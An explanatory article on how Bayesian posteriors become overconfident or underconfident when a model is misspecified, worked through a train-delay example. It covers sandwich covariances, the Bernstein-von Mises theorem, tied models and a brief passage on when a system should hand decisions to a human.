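# Bayesian overconfidence when the model is wrong, and when AI systems should defer to humans

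## What does it mean for a Bayesian system to be overconfident when its model is wrong?

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which probabilities represent degrees of belief. A Bayesian system starts with a set of candidate descriptions of how the data arise, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in. Researchers and engineers value the method because it produces a whole distribution, so every answer comes with a measure of how sure the system is. That measure rests on the assumption that one of the candidates is correct. The assumption almost never holds in practice, as Jewson (2026) notes in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, yet the probability usually concentrates on some candidate anyway. People use "overconfidence" for at least three different failures that result, and a system can have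 one without the others.

### A small example

Suppose a system has to learn how late a certain train runs. Its model is that each day's delay, in minutes, comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of exactly 1. The unknown θ is the model's parameter. The prior is the distribution the system gives θ before it sees any data: here, a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. The likelihood is the probability density that the model gives to the observed delays y at each value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one, which gives the posterior:

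$$\pi(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)\,d\theta}$$

After 24 days with an average delay of one minute, the posterior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0.96 and standard deviation 0.2. Its 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.57 to 1.35 minutes. To forecast tomorrow's delay, the system averages the forecasts of all values of θ, weighted by the posterior. This average, called the posterior predictive, has a much wider 95% interval, from about one minute early to three minutes late, because delays would vary from day to day even if θ were known.

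A 95% credible interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing θ, given the observed data. Its coverage is how often, over repeated datasets, intervals built in the same way contain the value they are meant to contain. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) stress in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that credible intervals have no general guarantee of coverage, although posterior probability and coverage agree in large samples when the model is right and reasonably smooth.

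### When no candidate is right

Jewson calls a model misspecified when no value of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. If the train's delays really have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, no value of θ can reproduce their distribution, because θ only moves the bell curve left or right without changing its width.

Some choices still come closer than others, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With p₀ for the true density and p_θ for the model's density at θ, it is

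$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\int p_0(x)\,\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx$$

This is the log-probability that a forecaster loses, on average over real outcomes, by using p_θ in place of the true distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the train model it equals C + (μ − θ)²/2, where μ is the true mean delay and C depends on the true distribution but not on θ. The divergence is therefore smallest at θ = μ, where it equals C, which is about 0.81 when the true standard deviation is 2.

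The minimising value is called the pseudo-true parameter, θ*. Under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates around it as data accumulate. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a study of Bayesian models that predict clinical outcomes, points out that the regression coefficients of a misspecified model have no counterpart in the population. They converge to pseudo-true values because those are the closest available. Jewson observes that more data gradually reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a wrong likelihood.

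### Three different failures

If we first take θ* as the target, the system shows interval overconfidence, because its 95% credible interval contains θ* in only about 67% of datasets. After n days, the posterior standard deviation under the model is about 1/√n, but the real delays make the estimate vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval extends 1.96 of the model's standard deviations to either side of the estimate, which is only 0.98 of the real ones. The coverage stays at 67% however long the system watches the train.

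Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, use the same model with an arbitrary true variance to show that the interval can be too narrow or too wide. If the real standard deviation is half a minute, the interval contains θ* more than 99.9% of the time. So a wrong model can make a system underconfident rather than overconfident.

An interval can also cover θ* at the stated rate and still miss the quantity the user wanted. Suppose a passenger wants to know the median delay, and delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 minute, with many short delays and a few long ones. The mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so the system uses θ for both. The exponential's median is 0.69 minutes. Its variance is 1, as the model assumes, so in large samples the 95% interval covers θ* = 1 about 95% of the time. After 10,000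 days, the interval extends 0.02 minutes on either side of the estimate and practically never contains the median.

Economists often meet this problem. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) describes an analyst who wants the average effect of a treatment over everybody and estimates it with an instrumental variable, such as a random nudge that makes some people more likely to take the treatment. The usual model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If it does not, the estimate converges (under a standard further condition) to the average effect among the people whose choice the nudge changed. With a single instrument, some parameter value still satisfies the model's one equation exactly, so checking that equation cannot reveal the error. The paper classes this error as econometric, as opposed to statistical, misspecification, which means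 that a model can miss the quantity of interest even when it fits the data.

They then ask when a Bayesian who cares about the true quantity would become certain that it equals the pseudo-true value. To set sampling error aside, they assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly. Within the class of priors they study, certainty requires the analyst to believe that the model's error is negligible, and to keep believing it is as small as the data permit even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. That would be a strange belief about most models, and the result fails under seemingly small changes to the prior. This suggests that a narrow posterior around θ* is weak evidence about anything other than θ*. Andrews and colleagues offer intervals that are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen as the model's equations fit the data worse. Even these need assumptions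 about the error, because if it can take any form, every value of the true quantity is compatible with every dataset.

The remaining failure is predictive overconfidence, in which a system's predictions are wrong more often, or by more, than its stated uncertainty implies. In *Position*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) define the relevant coverage as how often a new outcome falls inside an interval that should contain it with a stated probability, averaged over training sets and new cases. If the true standard deviation is 2, the train system's 95% forecast interval contains about 67% of future delays.

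More data do not help here either. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain that in a large sample the posterior predictive is effectively the forecast of the single best-fitting model, so it has the same errors as that model. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 points from a sine wave. The posterior tightens around the line as the sample grows, even though the line does not match the wave. McLatchie and colleagues contrast this with how scientists behave. Measurements of the universe's expansion rate contradict the standard cosmological model's prediction, and more such measurements do not make cosmologists surer of the model.

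The interval for θ* and the forecast can fail separately, although they fail at the same rate for the train with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose instead that the real standard deviation is 1, but a clerical error enters every delay twice. The system counts twice as much data as it has, so its 95% interval for θ contains the true value only about 83% of the time, while its forecasts for a new day are sound once the sample is large. For the exponential train, the interval for θ* is sound, and even the 95% forecast interval catches nearly 95% of delays, but the model underestimates how often long delays occur. It predicts a delay of more than four minutes once in about 740 days, when the actual rate is once in 55.

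### Not knowing the parameter, and noise

A forecast can be uncertain because the system has not pinned down θ, or because outcomes vary even at a known θ. The first part is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a dice game. Haußmann and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance, which for a new outcome y₊ reads

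$$\mathrm{Var}(y_+\mid y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_+\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid y}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_+\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For the train, this is 1 + 0.04 after 24 days and 1 + 0.0001 after 9,999 days. By then, according to the model, there is almost nothing left to learn. If the real variance is 4, the two terms leave out most of the uncertainty about tomorrow's delay.

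Both terms are calculated inside the model, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between them is clear only there. What counts as noise in one model may be missing knowledge in another. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model that is too simple. A second paper titled *Position* (2025), on language-model agents, reports that some researchers call this error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the model stays the same, and that others object because a richer model would remove it. Haußmann and colleagues call it epistemic. The classification matters less than whether the system's stated uncertainty includes the error. A train model that also learned its standard deviation would find the value 2 and correct its forecasts. A straight line with a learned noise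 level would treat its distance from the sine wave as noise. Its forecast band would then be about right on average over the inputs, but too wide where the line crosses the wave and too narrow where the line is far from it.

A system that defers passes a decision to a human when it is unsure, so an overconfident system may defer too rarely. Suppose the train system may tell passengers that a four-minute connection is safe if the chance of missing it is below 1%, and must otherwise ask a dispatcher. With θ close to 1, it calculates a chance of 0.13% and answers without asking. If the real standard deviation is 2 minutes, passengers miss the connection about 6.7% of the time. Basing deferral only on the epistemic term would not help, because that term shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, whether or not the model is any good. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns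 against inferring a model's accuracy from its subjective uncertainty.

### What the posterior means without a true model

If no value of θ is true, it is hard to say what a 95% probability that θ lies between 0.57 and 1.35 is a probability of. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, quote the statistician Goldstein's verdict from 1981 that Bayesian analysis has "no obvious meaning" in this case. Their way out is to stop treating Bayes' rule as conditioning on a true model and to read it as the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over θ, the posterior is the one that minimises

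$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is small when q puts its weight on parameter values that fit the data. The second grows as q moves away from the prior π. Their sum equals the divergence of q from the ordinary posterior, minus log p(y), where p(y) is the normalising constant in Bayes' rule. That constant does not depend on q, so the q that minimises the sum is the ordinary posterior.

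The idea goes back to Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, who minimised the same expression up to that constant but interpreted it as the output information of a processing rule minus its input information. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are the posterior and p(y). Bayes' rule makes the difference exactly zero, so it neither loses nor adds information. In the published discussion, José Bernardo objected that the axioms of information theory justify using logarithms of probabilities, but a likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ. A simpler limitation is that a rule that passes on all of its input also passes on any mistake in the likelihood.

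Bissiri and colleagues avoid Bernardo's objection by treating the first term as a loss. They require the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, and prove that the penalty for departing from the prior must then be the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The prior and posterior then express beliefs about θ*, the value with the lowest expected loss, which exists whether or not the model is true. Jewson considers this the clearest account of what a Bayesian analysis does when its model is wrong.

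The optimisation problem has a solution whatever weight the loss is given, so solving it does not guarantee proper coverage, which has to be secured by other means. For the train, the loss on each day is half the squared distance between the delay and θ, plus a constant. Multiplying that loss by a weight w leaves θ* unchanged but changes the posterior's standard deviation to about 1/√(wn). When the real standard deviation is 2, a weight of 1/4 would give the interval its proper coverage. Bissiri and colleagues keep the weight at 1 whenever the loss is a negative log-likelihood, even if the likelihood only approximates the truth, and in the train example that weight gives 67% coverage. For other losses they leave the weight open and suggest several ways to set it, including matching the posterior to intervals with known coverage.

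Forecasts have no guarantee either. The first term scores each value of θ separately and then averages the scores, whereas the quality of a forecast depends on the score of the averaged forecast. McLatchie and colleagues show that these two aims diverge once the model is wrong, and they propose a posterior that scores the averaged forecast directly and stays spread out under many kinds of misspecification. Melev and Kauermann take the stronger position that solving an optimisation problem gives no statement of uncertainty about the solution. They would read the posterior as a set of weights on an ensemble of models, so that a 95% interval is a range containing 95% of the weight. The weights don't determine how often such an interval contains the real outcome, so they propose to measure this and recalibrate the interval on separate data.

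## Are credible intervals too narrow when the model is wrong?

When delays have a standard deviation of 2 minutes and the train model assumes 1, its 95% credible intervals contain the pseudo-true mean only about 67% of the time. This is a special case of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, a general result about posteriors in large samples. The theorem implies that credible intervals have close to their stated coverage if the model is true. A later version shows that they can be too narrow or too wide when the model is wrong, and by how much.

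### When the model is true

Suppose that n independent observations y come from the model's own density at some value θ₀. The maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂ₙ, is the parameter value that gives those observations the highest probability density. The classical theorem, as Kleijn and van der Vaart state it, is that

$$\sup_B\left|\,\Pi_n(B\mid y)-N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\ \tfrac{1}{n}I(\theta_0)^{-1}\right)\!(B)\,\right|\;\to\;0\quad\text{in probability.}$$

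Here Πₙ(B | y) is the posterior probability that θ lies in a set B, and the other term is the probability of the same set under a normal distribution. The supremum is the largest difference between the two over all sets, so in a large sample they are nearly equal on every set. I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at θ₀. When the curve is sharper, each observation provides more information about θ and the posterior is narrower. The prior does not affect the limit as long as its density is continuous and positive near θ₀. Laplace, Bernstein and von Mises proved early versions between 1820 and 1931, and Lucien Le Cam proved a more general one in 1953.

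The theorem describes the posterior from a single dataset, but coverage also depends on how the estimate θ̂ₙ varies across datasets. When the model is true, θ̂ₙ is also approximately normal, centred at θ₀ with the same covariance as the posterior, I(θ₀)⁻¹/n. The posterior's spread around the estimate therefore matches the estimate's spread around θ₀, so an interval of 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate contains θ₀ in about 95% of datasets.

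### When the model is wrong

Kleijn and van der Vaart keep this setting but let the observations come from any distribution p₀, whether or not the model contains it. The posterior still becomes normal. Its centre is still the maximum-likelihood estimate, which now approaches the pseudo-true parameter θ*, and its covariance is V⁻¹/n:

$$\sup_B\left|\,\Pi_n(B\mid y)-N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\ \tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}\right)\!(B)\,\right|\;\to\;0\quad\text{in probability.}$$

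V is the curvature of the expected negative log-likelihood at θ*, with the expectation taken over the real data. It equals the Fisher information if the model is true. Besides a well-behaved prior, the result needs these conditions:

- One parameter value, θ*, is closest to the true distribution, and it lies inside the parameter space rather than on its edge.
- V is invertible, so the fit gets worse in every direction as θ moves away from θ*. A model with redundant parameters fails this condition.
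- The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows.
- The log-likelihood is close to a quadratic function within a distance of about 1/√n from θ*. Statisticians call this local asymptotic normality.
- The posterior concentrates at the root-n rate, which means that nearly all of its probability ends up within a small multiple of 1/√n from θ*.

Kleijn and van der Vaart derive the last condition from simpler ones, so it assumes less of the conclusion than it seems to. Given some smoothness, it is roughly enough that a statistical test can distinguish θ* from parameters at any fixed distance from it. Such tests exist whenever the parameter space is closed and bounded and the likelihood ratios vary continuously with θ. The requirement that the number of parameters be fixed is harder to relax. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) describes a finite-sample version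 of the theorem whose error bound is small when the cube of the number of parameters is small compared with n. With 100 parameters, that would take well over a million observations. Wide neural networks also break several of the other conditions.

### Why the posterior ignores the error

The proof is short in outline. It measures θ on a magnified scale, h = √n(θ − θ*), so that a fixed range of h covers an ever smaller range of θ. Over that small range the prior density is practically constant and cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves only the likelihood. By local asymptotic normality,

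$$\log\frac{p_{\theta^*+h/\sqrt n}(y)}{p_{\theta^*}(y)}\;\approx\; h^{\top}V\Delta_n-\tfrac12 h^{\top}Vh,\qquad \Delta_n=V^{-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\log p_{\theta^*}(y_i).$$

Completing the square turns the right-hand side into −½(h − Δₙ)ᵀV(h − Δₙ) plus a term without h, which also cancels. This leaves the logarithm of a normal density with mean Δₙ and covariance V⁻¹. The range of h can then grow slowly to cover all values, because root-n concentration leaves almost no posterior probability outside it. Since Δₙ differs from √n(θ̂ₙ − θ*) by a vanishing amount, the posterior on the original scale is centred at θ̂ₙ with covariance V⁻¹/n.

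This argument does not assume that the model is true. The curvature of the log-likelihood alone determines the width of the posterior, and the real variability of the data affects only its centre, Δₙ.

That variability is easy to work out. Each gradient ∇log p in the sum has mean zero, because θ* minimises the expected negative log-likelihood, and its variance is J. By the central limit theorem the sum, once divided by √n, is approximately normal with variance J, and multiplying it by V⁻¹ gives

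$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta^*)\;\to\;N\!\left(0,\;V^{-1}JV^{-1}\right).$$

So over repeated datasets the estimate has covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. (The introduction to Kleijn and van der Vaart's paper misprints the formula with V in place of V⁻¹, but the body gives it correctly.) Taking the posterior mean or median as the estimate makes no difference, because both have the same limiting distribution.

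The posterior variance is V⁻¹/n, which is correct only if J equals V. The two are equal when the model is true. A probability density integrates to 1 at every θ, and differentiating that integral twice shows that the expected curvature equals the variance of the gradient when both are computed under the model's own density. When the data come from some other distribution p₀, both are computed under p₀ instead, and they may differ.

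With a single parameter, the posterior's standard deviation is √(V/J) times the real one. In large samples a 95% credible interval therefore covers θ* with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{V/J}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sample size does not appear in this formula. Bochkina adds that when the true distribution is unknown, the sandwich is also the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator of θ* can have in a regular model. A posterior narrower than the sandwich thus reports more precision than any such estimator could deliver.

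### Too narrow, too wide, or both

In the train model the negative log-likelihood of one delay is (y − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Its curvature is 1, so V = 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood at θ* is y − θ*, and its variance is the real variance of the delays, so J = σ². This is Kleijn and van der Vaart's own example, and the formula gives these coverages:

| Real variance σ² | Reported SD ÷ real SD | Coverage of a 95% interval |
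|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 16% |

Coverage approaches zero as the real variance grows and 100% as it shrinks, so a wrong model can make the interval too narrow or too wide by any factor. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) simulated the same model with a real standard deviation of 1.3. The 68% intervals contained the mean about 56% of the time, matching the formula.

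A model that learned the variance would avoid this error, but not every error of the same kind. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (Hoff and Wakefield, 2012) simulated a regression in which the noise grows with the input x. Ordinary regression assumes the noise is equally large everywhere, and with 500 observations its 95% posterior intervals for the slope covered the right value only 68% of the time. Learning a single noise level does not help much, because the points with large x are the noisiest and also have the most influence on the slope. The average noise variance here is 5, so a model that learned it would give the slope a variance of 5/n. The sandwich variance is 21/n, which implies that the model's 95% intervals would cover the right value about 66% of the time.

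*Least-false Cox coefficients under affine follow-up contamination* (2026) finds a similar shortfall in the Cox model, a standard tool for analysing survival times. The intervals are classical, but their width comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, as it does for large-sample credible intervals. As one form of data contamination grows stronger, the coverage of 95% intervals falls towards 81%. At one strong setting, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made practically no difference to simulated coverage, which was 85.0% and 85.3% respectively.

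The intervals in these cases are all too narrow, but researchers usually pick simulations to show a danger, so the cases are weak evidence of how often each error occurs in practice. Theory gives no reason to expect one error more than the other. For linear regression, Buja and colleagues conclude in *Models as Approximations* that standard errors that assume the model is correct can differ from robust ones by any amount in either direction. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for credible sets in models with several levels.

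With more than one parameter, the same posterior can be too narrow for some quantities and too wide for others. Suppose a journey uses two trains, and a model for estimating their mean delays treats the delays as independent with variance 1. The variances really are 1, but bad weather tends to hold up both trains, so their delays have a correlation of 0.8. The interval for each mean has the right coverage. For the sum of the means, which matters to a passenger, the model gives a variance of 2/n when the real one is 3.6/n, so the interval is too narrow and its coverage drops to about 86%. For the difference, which matters to a planner comparing the trains, the model also gives 2/n, but the real variance is only 0.4/n, so the interval is too wide and its coverage exceeds 99.9%. Checking the parameters one at a time would reveal neither error, and Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot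 in general correct every parameter.

Many systems approximate the posterior because computing it exactly would take too long. A common method, variational Bayes, looks for the closest distribution in a simpler family, often one that treats the parameters as independent. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei (2019) prove that this approximation converges to the same θ* as the exact posterior and also becomes normal, but tends to be less spread out. Its intervals may still not be too narrow, because the exact posterior's intervals may be far too wide. They also show that the approximation's contribution to forecast error vanishes as data accumulate, leaving the error due to the wrong model.

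### Copied data

Copied records, like the delays that a clerical error entered twice, have the same effect as a real variance larger than the model assumes. Suppose the real variance is 1 but the system holds four copies of every delay. The average of the 4n records equals the average of the n real delays, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(4n), which is half as large. Coverage is therefore 67%, as it was when the real variance was 4.

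The sandwich gives the same answer when V and J are calculated per real delay rather than per record. Each real delay contributes a gradient of 4(y − θ*), which has variance J = 16, and a curvature of V = 4. The posterior gives V⁻¹ = 1/4, while the sandwich gives 16/4² = 1. In general, k copies of each observation reduce coverage as much as a real variance of k would.

The two faults show up differently in the data, however. If the real variance is 4, a histogram of the delays is twice as wide as the model's bell curve. Copied data give a histogram with the right shape, and the repetition is the only sign of the fault. Exact repeats are easy to find, but observations that are only similar, such as several measurements of the same patient, are harder to recognise as a problem.

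Such clusters can have a larger effect than four copies. *Scalable Bayesian Quantile Regression via EM and INLA* (2026) simulated clustered data and computed 95% Bayesian intervals that ignored the clusters. These intervals covered the true slopes in only 29% to 55% of datasets. In the train example, coverage would fall to 55% with about seven copies of every delay, and to 29% with about 28. A version of the sandwich that allows for the clusters raised coverage to between 89% and 99%.

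The sandwich needs an estimate of J, usually the average squared gradient in the data, and this estimate is poor in small samples. In Hoff and Wakefield's regression, sandwich intervals with a flat prior covered the slope 93% of the time with 500 observations but only 65% with ten. Treating J as unknown and averaging over its possible values raised coverage with ten observations to 87%, but made the intervals much wider. In large samples the correction improves decisions as well as coverage. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proves that replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance generally lowers the average loss of inferences about θ*. Andrews and colleagues quote Müller's condition that θ* must still be the quantity of interest.

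### Why more data can make things worse

So far, more data have left coverage of θ* where it was. Coverage of some other quantity can collapse, as it did for the passenger who wanted the median of exponential delays. The collapse is gradual enough to follow if the delays are less skewed, with a variance of 1 and a median 0.2 minutes below the mean. V and J are both 1, so in large samples the interval covers the mean 95% of the time. The median lies 0.2√n posterior standard deviations away from θ*, and this distance grows with the sample:

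| Days observed | 95% interval extends | Coverage of the mean | Coverage of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.39 minutes | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | ±0.20 minutes | 95% | 48% |
| 400 | ±0.10 minutes | 95% | 2% |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 minutes | 95% | practically 0% |

In a small sample, the interval is often wide enough to include the median despite the model's error. More data narrow the interval without reducing the error, so the interval eventually misses the median. Using the sandwich covariance doesn't widen the interval, because with V = J it equals the posterior covariance.

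Nachman and Thaler show the same thing in a more realistic setting. They simulated particle collisions to estimate the strong coupling constant, which sets the strength of the force between quarks. The true value in the simulation was 0.160, but the fitted model had two other settings wrong, so its estimate settled near 0.156. The standard interval kept narrowing around that value as the number of collisions grew. They point out that sandwich intervals would also narrow around the wrong value, and they propose an interval that stops shrinking once a goodness-of-fit test detects the model's error.

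How much this matters depends on whether anyone wants to know θ*. Hoff and Wakefield point out that θ* has a clear meaning in a large class of models, the exponential families. These models summarise the data through certain averages, and at θ* they match the true values of those averages. The train model matches the true mean delay whatever the shape of the distribution, and a linear regression gives the straight line that best fits the whole population. Large-sample intervals for such quantities are sound when they use the sandwich, even though the model is wrong.

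Other researchers doubt that this often helps. Wu and Martin (2020) observe in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that the pseudo-true value often has no meaning outside the model. David Freedman argues in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) that the sandwich estimator adds little if the model is nearly right, and that if the model is badly wrong, it may correct the variance of an estimate whose target is meaningless. This problem is less severe for quantities such as the mean delay, where the model can be badly wrong about the variance and still have a useful target, but it applies fully to the median.

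The political scientists King and Roberts add that if a model is wrong enough for its own standard errors to differ from the robust ones, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that the rest of it is correct. On this view, the gap between V and J is useful mainly as a warning. Buja and colleagues offer a test for significant gaps in regression. But a model can be wrong without producing a gap. V and J are equal for the skewed delays, so comparing them would give no warning, however many days the system observes.

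## Does the posterior always settle on the best model available?

The large-sample results on coverage assume that the posterior ends up close to a single best parameter value, θ*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. How fast it does so depends on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near those candidates. But if several candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may put nearly all its probability on one of them by chance. And if the model is large relative to the data, the posterior can favour candidates much worse than the best one.

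### A fair coin and two wrong models

Suppose that a coin is fair, but a system considers only two possibilities: the probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. It starts by giving each a probability of one half. Both are wrong by the same amount, since each has a divergence of 0.02 from the fair coin. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use this example to show what Bayes' rule does with a tie. After n tosses with x heads, the posterior odds are

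$$\frac{P(0.6\mid x)}{P(0.4\mid x)}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{2x-n}=1.5^{\,2x-n}.$$

The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk, moving up or down by 0.41 with equal probability at each toss. The walk has no tendency to go either way, because neither model is better, but its typical distance from the starting point grows with √n. After 1,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to one.

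A difference of 12 is already enough to give one model over 99% of the posterior. After 1,000 tosses, only the 11 outcomes from 495 to 505 heads keep both models above 1%, and these become less and less likely as the tosses accumulate:

| Tosses | Chance that one model has over 99% of the posterior |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

The favoured model is 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, although fair tosses contain no evidence that either is better. A random walk of this kind keeps returning to its starting point, so a system that keeps observing tosses will swing between near certainty in one model and near certainty in the other indefinitely. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave an early example of a posterior that never converges to any distribution over the best-fitting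 candidates.

The system's forecasts also get worse. Before the first toss, it averages the two models equally and forecasts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct. After 1,000 tosses, its forecast is usually very close to 0.4 or 0.6. The posterior moves away from the correct mixture because Bayes' rule weights each model by how well it explains the whole sequence, assuming that one of them produced all of it.

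Adding a third candidate of 0.5, or allowing every value between 0.4 and 0.6, would solve the problem. One could therefore argue that the user made the mistake by leaving the truth out, and that the calculation is right given its assumptions. Yang and Zhu accept that this position may be legitimate, but they consider such extreme sensitivity to the assumed model undesirable in a method of inference. They also note that some methods behave differently. The bootstrap measures support for a model by resampling the data many times and counting how often that model fits best. For the fair coin, its support for either model is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, instead of concentrating near the two ends.

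### Near ties and evolutionary trees

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause similar trouble. If the two candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually settles on it. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this stays above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The problem depends on the two models erring in opposite directions. When the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the posterior settles on the better one without first strongly favoring the worse one.

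A tie is also less harmful if the best-fitting versions of the tied models make the same predictions. Suppose a passenger asks whether a train's mean delay is above or below one minute, when it is exactly one minute. Both answers fit best at a mean of one minute, where they coincide. In large samples, if the model has the right variance, the posterior probability of "above" is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so one answer gets more than 99% probability in only 2% of datasets. That rises to about 24% if the real standard deviation is 2 minutes and the model assumes 1. But anyone who looked at the estimated mean would see that it was close to one minute and that the question hardly mattered.

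Yang and Zhu's practical concern is evolutionary trees, which biologists reconstruct from DNA. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind, in 1996, gave a tree of five great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Values of 100% later became so common that researchers often report only the lower ones. Some of this confidence must be misplaced, because different models of how DNA changes can produce conflicting trees from the same data.

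Every candidate tree comes with such a model, which is always too simple, so all the candidates are wrong. Yang and Zhu argue that they are often nearly equally wrong. To test this, they simulated DNA from four species in which some positions changed faster than others, then analysed it with a model in which all positions change at the same rate. The true tree contained one very short branch, so it was only slightly better than the two alternatives. With 10,000 positions, the true tree received less than 1% of the posterior in 25% of datasets, and a wrong tree received more than 99% in 16.6%. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on the true tree, but wrong trees got strong support too often over a range wider than 1,000 to 100,000 positions.

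A competing explanation is that positions in a DNA sequence depend on one another, so a model that treats them as independent counts the same information several times, as the train system did with copied delays. This should make posteriors more extreme for the parts of DNA that code for proteins than for the rest, where positions probably evolve more independently. But the noncoding parts give the more extreme posteriors, which counts against dependence as the whole explanation. The simulations, however, show only that near ties can produce spurious certainty, not how much of the certainty in published trees comes from them.

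### A regression with too many easy points

The coin's problem disappears if the system can choose any probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but the posterior can still fail to settle on the best available model when parameters are continuous. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives an example in ordinary linear regression.

The task is to predict an outcome Y from up to 50 input variables, or covariates. Only the first four matter:

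$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\text{noise}.$$

The system is not given this information. It considers 51 models, which use none of the covariates, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Its prior favours the smaller models, and it learns the coefficients and the noise variance from the data. Every model assumes the noise has the same variance for all inputs.

In the control experiment, this assumption is correct and the noise variance is 1/40. In the main experiment, a fair coin toss decides whether each observation is "easy", with all covariates and the outcome exactly zero, or follows the equation above with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance is therefore again 1/40. There are no outliers, and the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, so one would expect them to help.

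The best candidate is the same in both experiments. It uses four covariates, with the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40. To see why, let R(β) be the average squared error of a prediction with coefficients β. The expected negative log-likelihood of a candidate with variance σ² is

$$\frac{R(\beta)}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

For any fixed σ², this is smallest at the coefficients with the lowest squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero then gives σ² = R(β). So the best candidate predicts as accurately as any linear rule can, and its variance σ² equals its average squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen call the second property reliability. It holds only on average, because the candidate's squared error is 0 at the easy points and 1/20, twice σ², at the others. Even so, a system that settled on this candidate would predict well and correctly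 estimate its overall accuracy.

Grünwald and van Ommen measured how far ordinary Bayes was from this ideal, averaging over 30 runs. They recorded its squared error, the number of covariates in its most probable model, and its self-confidence ratio, which is the actual expected squared error divided by the squared error it predicts. A reliable system has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means predictive overconfidence.

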